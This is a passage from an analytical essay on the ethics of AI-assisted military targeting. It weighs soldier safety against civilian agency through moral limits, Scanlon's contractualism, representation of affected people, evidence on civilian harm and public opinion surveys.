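A force could instead refuse to impose some losses of agency, whatever it would gain from them. The law of war already sets this kind of limit to protect people who surrender. A small patrol deep in enemy territory might be much safer if it shot its prisoners, but the law forbids this however many soldiers it would save. People who accept the dignity argument would apply the same kind of limit to weapons that select people to kill.

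For targeting software, the limit might forbid anyone to approve a strike on a home without examining evidence from outside the software. Fast approval would then be unacceptable even though it saves 1.5 soldiers. The limit would also be easier to apply under pressure than a calculation, since an officer with a patrol in danger will be tempted to conclude that the gains from a strike outweigh the losses.

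It is hard to decide how many deaths to accept for the sake of a moral limit. If slow review led to the deaths of 150 soldiers and saved no civilians, few people would insist on it. Defenders of moral limits often allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe, but they then have to decide how many deaths are catastrophic. An armed force could also word the limit so loosely that a glance at a second screen would satisfy it.

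Limits work best when a breach is easy to recognise and obeying them is not ruinous. The ban on killing people who surrender meets both conditions fairly well. A rule that every family must have a say before a strike does not, because a warning call may let fighters escape or prepare an ambush. An armed force could reasonably treat the chance to surrender as an absolute requirement and allow the warning call to be omitted only for a good reason.

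### Reasons for each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. To apply this test, one compares individuals' objections without adding them up. A force choosing between slow and fast would therefore ask how it could justify its choice to a single soldier and to a single resident.

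Suppose the operation involves 400 soldiers and 3,000 residents. Slow review gives each soldier a 0.5 percent chance of dying, and fast approval reduces it to 0.125 percent. Each resident has a 0.1 percent chance of dying under either process. The soldier can object to slow review because it adds 0.375 percentage points to the risk of death. The resident can object to fast approval because it removes the chance to explain, though it does not raise the resident's risk of death. The soldier's objection seems stronger, at least if the resident has another way to correct a mistake.

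The method gives a more troubling answer if fast approval kills six civilians. Each resident's risk then doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, which is still a much smaller increase than the extra risk to each soldier under slow review. Because the risk to soldiers is concentrated on fewer people, comparing individuals seems to favour fast approval even though it leads to more deaths in total. Someone who accepts Margalit and Walzer's premise can reply that an unarmed resident has a stronger objection to the same amount of risk, but that objection would have to be almost four times as strong to reverse the result.

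Comparing individuals is more useful for exposing unfair burdens. In the invented city, software wrongly flags minority homes six times as often as majority ones. A low average error rate does not give a minority household a reason to accept the extra risk, and neither does the explanation that old police files are mostly about its group. To justify the risk, the force would have to show that it could not reduce the difference without putting someone else in comparable danger.

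### Someone to speak for affected people

These comparisons depend on knowing what affected people lose, but those making them usually work for the armed force. The UK Ministry of Defence requires its teams to assess effects on civilians and targets, but a team of engineers and officers may miss some. Representatives of affected people could take part in the assessment. Former residents might point out that three generations share a house, or that men gather at dusk for funerals. A lawyer with security clearance could examine secret error rates and argue against the project on behalf of the people it endangers.

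Representatives of the affected people can help to reduce the loss of agency as well as measure it. They might propose a telephone line for families to correct mistakes, or a warning that works for people without smartphones. Some of these measures would not make soldiers any less safe. If there were time for the software to send an automatic message while the patrol was still on its way, the force might not have to choose between the phone call and the soldiers' safety.

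The obvious weakness is that nobody can consent on a family's behalf. Exiles may have their own reasons to support or oppose a war, and an enemy could use the telephone line to protect fighters. A ministry could also invite representatives and ignore them. The representatives would have more influence if the official who approves the system had to answer their objections in writing and an auditor could read the answers.

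Information from affected people also has to reach whoever approves a strike. In April 2024, Israeli strikes in Gaza killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, although the charity had coordinated the convoy's movements with the Israeli army.

Representation cannot settle every conflict. If the force must still choose between the phone calls and 1.5 soldiers after everyone has spoken, it has to decide whether to weigh the households' loss against the gain to soldiers, treat it as a limit on what the force may do, or treat it as a burden that the force must be able to justify to each household. But it will at least base that decision on the households' actual losses rather than a design team's guess about them.

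### Does AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of military AI often argue that it eases this trade-off. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more ethically than human soldiers. He reasons that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until a target is confirmed. He adds that it does not act out of fear or revenge and can quickly combine information from many sensors. Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke its rules.

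Arkin compares these machines with how soldiers actually behave. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about 10 percent reported mistreating them. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that human judgement protects civilians. The drone operators in Kherson, for example, had full control of their drones and used them to hunt people on bicycles.

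However, some of the promised benefits do not depend on autonomy. A remotely controlled robot can also wait for certainty, because its operator is not in danger. Software without emotions can still repeat the prejudices of the people who compiled its data. To block the strike, the ethical governor would need information that children are inside the house, which is often unavailable.

Most targeting software in use today also differs from the machine Arkin described, because it helps people find and approve more targets in less time. Suppose one civilian dies for every two strikes, and AI halves this to one for every four. A force carrying out 100 strikes would then kill 25 civilians instead of 50. If it used the faster process to carry out 1,000 strikes, it would kill 250. Its officials could truthfully say that each strike had become safer. They might add that more strikes would end the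 war sooner, but they would need evidence for that too.

There is very little public evidence that AI targeting has reduced civilian harm in war. Airwars found none in its study of Somalia, where deaths rose after AI came into use, although looser rules for strikes may explain the rise. Figures from the 2026 campaign against Iran cover speed and volume but do not compare civilian deaths with and without the software. Tools that look for civilians near a target may well save lives, but company demonstrations cannot establish this. Even if such a tool succeeded, that would not show that software for generating targets is safe.

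GC REAIM's demand for verified evidence applies to both sides of this argument. The claim that AI targeting protects civilians is unproven, and so is the claim that AI caused the rise in Somalia. The British case for using AI depends on a system being "demonstrably beneficial", so the ministry that wants to use it must prove the benefit.

Armed forces could produce better evidence when they introduce a tool that warns of civilians. They could give it to some units several months before others and have an independent team count civilian deaths in both groups. If the two groups faced similar fighting, a difference in total deaths would be much more informative than a difference in how fast the units worked. The team would also need to report deaths per strike, to separate the tool's accuracy from the number of attacks.

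### What the public accepts

Another way to settle the balance might be to ask people what they find acceptable. In January 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from a system that recommends evacuation routes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

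People were less willing to accept lethal uses of military AI than non-lethal ones, and the fully autonomous defence system had the least support in every country. But average support fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only once, when British participants rated that system 3.89. On average, participants in all nine countries accepted the use of AI to identify potential targets for air strikes.

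Support for military AI was most closely linked to the belief that AI is good for society in general. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits went with 0.45 points more support. People who were readier to use military force were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines that make life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support across the six uses combined, though it went with lower support for the fully autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they expected adversaries to use it, but Jungherr and colleagues stress that a survey taken at one time cannot establish the reason.

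These results are useful to a government that wants to know what its voters will tolerate. They are weak evidence on whether fast approval is justified, because no participant had to choose between soldiers and civilians or was told how long an officer would spend on each house. Liking AI because it helps the economy is also different from judging how often it mistakes a family home for an enemy position.

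The survey also left out people in active conflict zones, including Ukraine, so it mostly measured the opinions of people who are not at risk from these systems. Asking people in Gaza or Kherson would be fairer, though difficult to do safely. Even there, a majority's opinion could not establish what a force owes to a minority whose homes the software flags six times as often as the majority's.

In an earlier survey, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans about an imagined war with Iran. About 60 percent approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. In terms of deaths, that choice makes sense only if a civilian's life counts for less than one hundredth of a soldier's. The result is a strong warning against deciding such questions by majority when, as here, the people who would be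 killed have no vote.

Public opinion has a small place in the law of war. Under the Martens Clause, which GC REAIM links to the principle of humanity, people in war remain under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners against autonomous weapons have cited polls as evidence of what that conscience requires. The low support for fully autonomous lethal force in all nine countries gives their argument some support, although most participants' answers fell well short of calling for a ban. The finding does not apply to the case of the family in the house, because an officer approves that strike.
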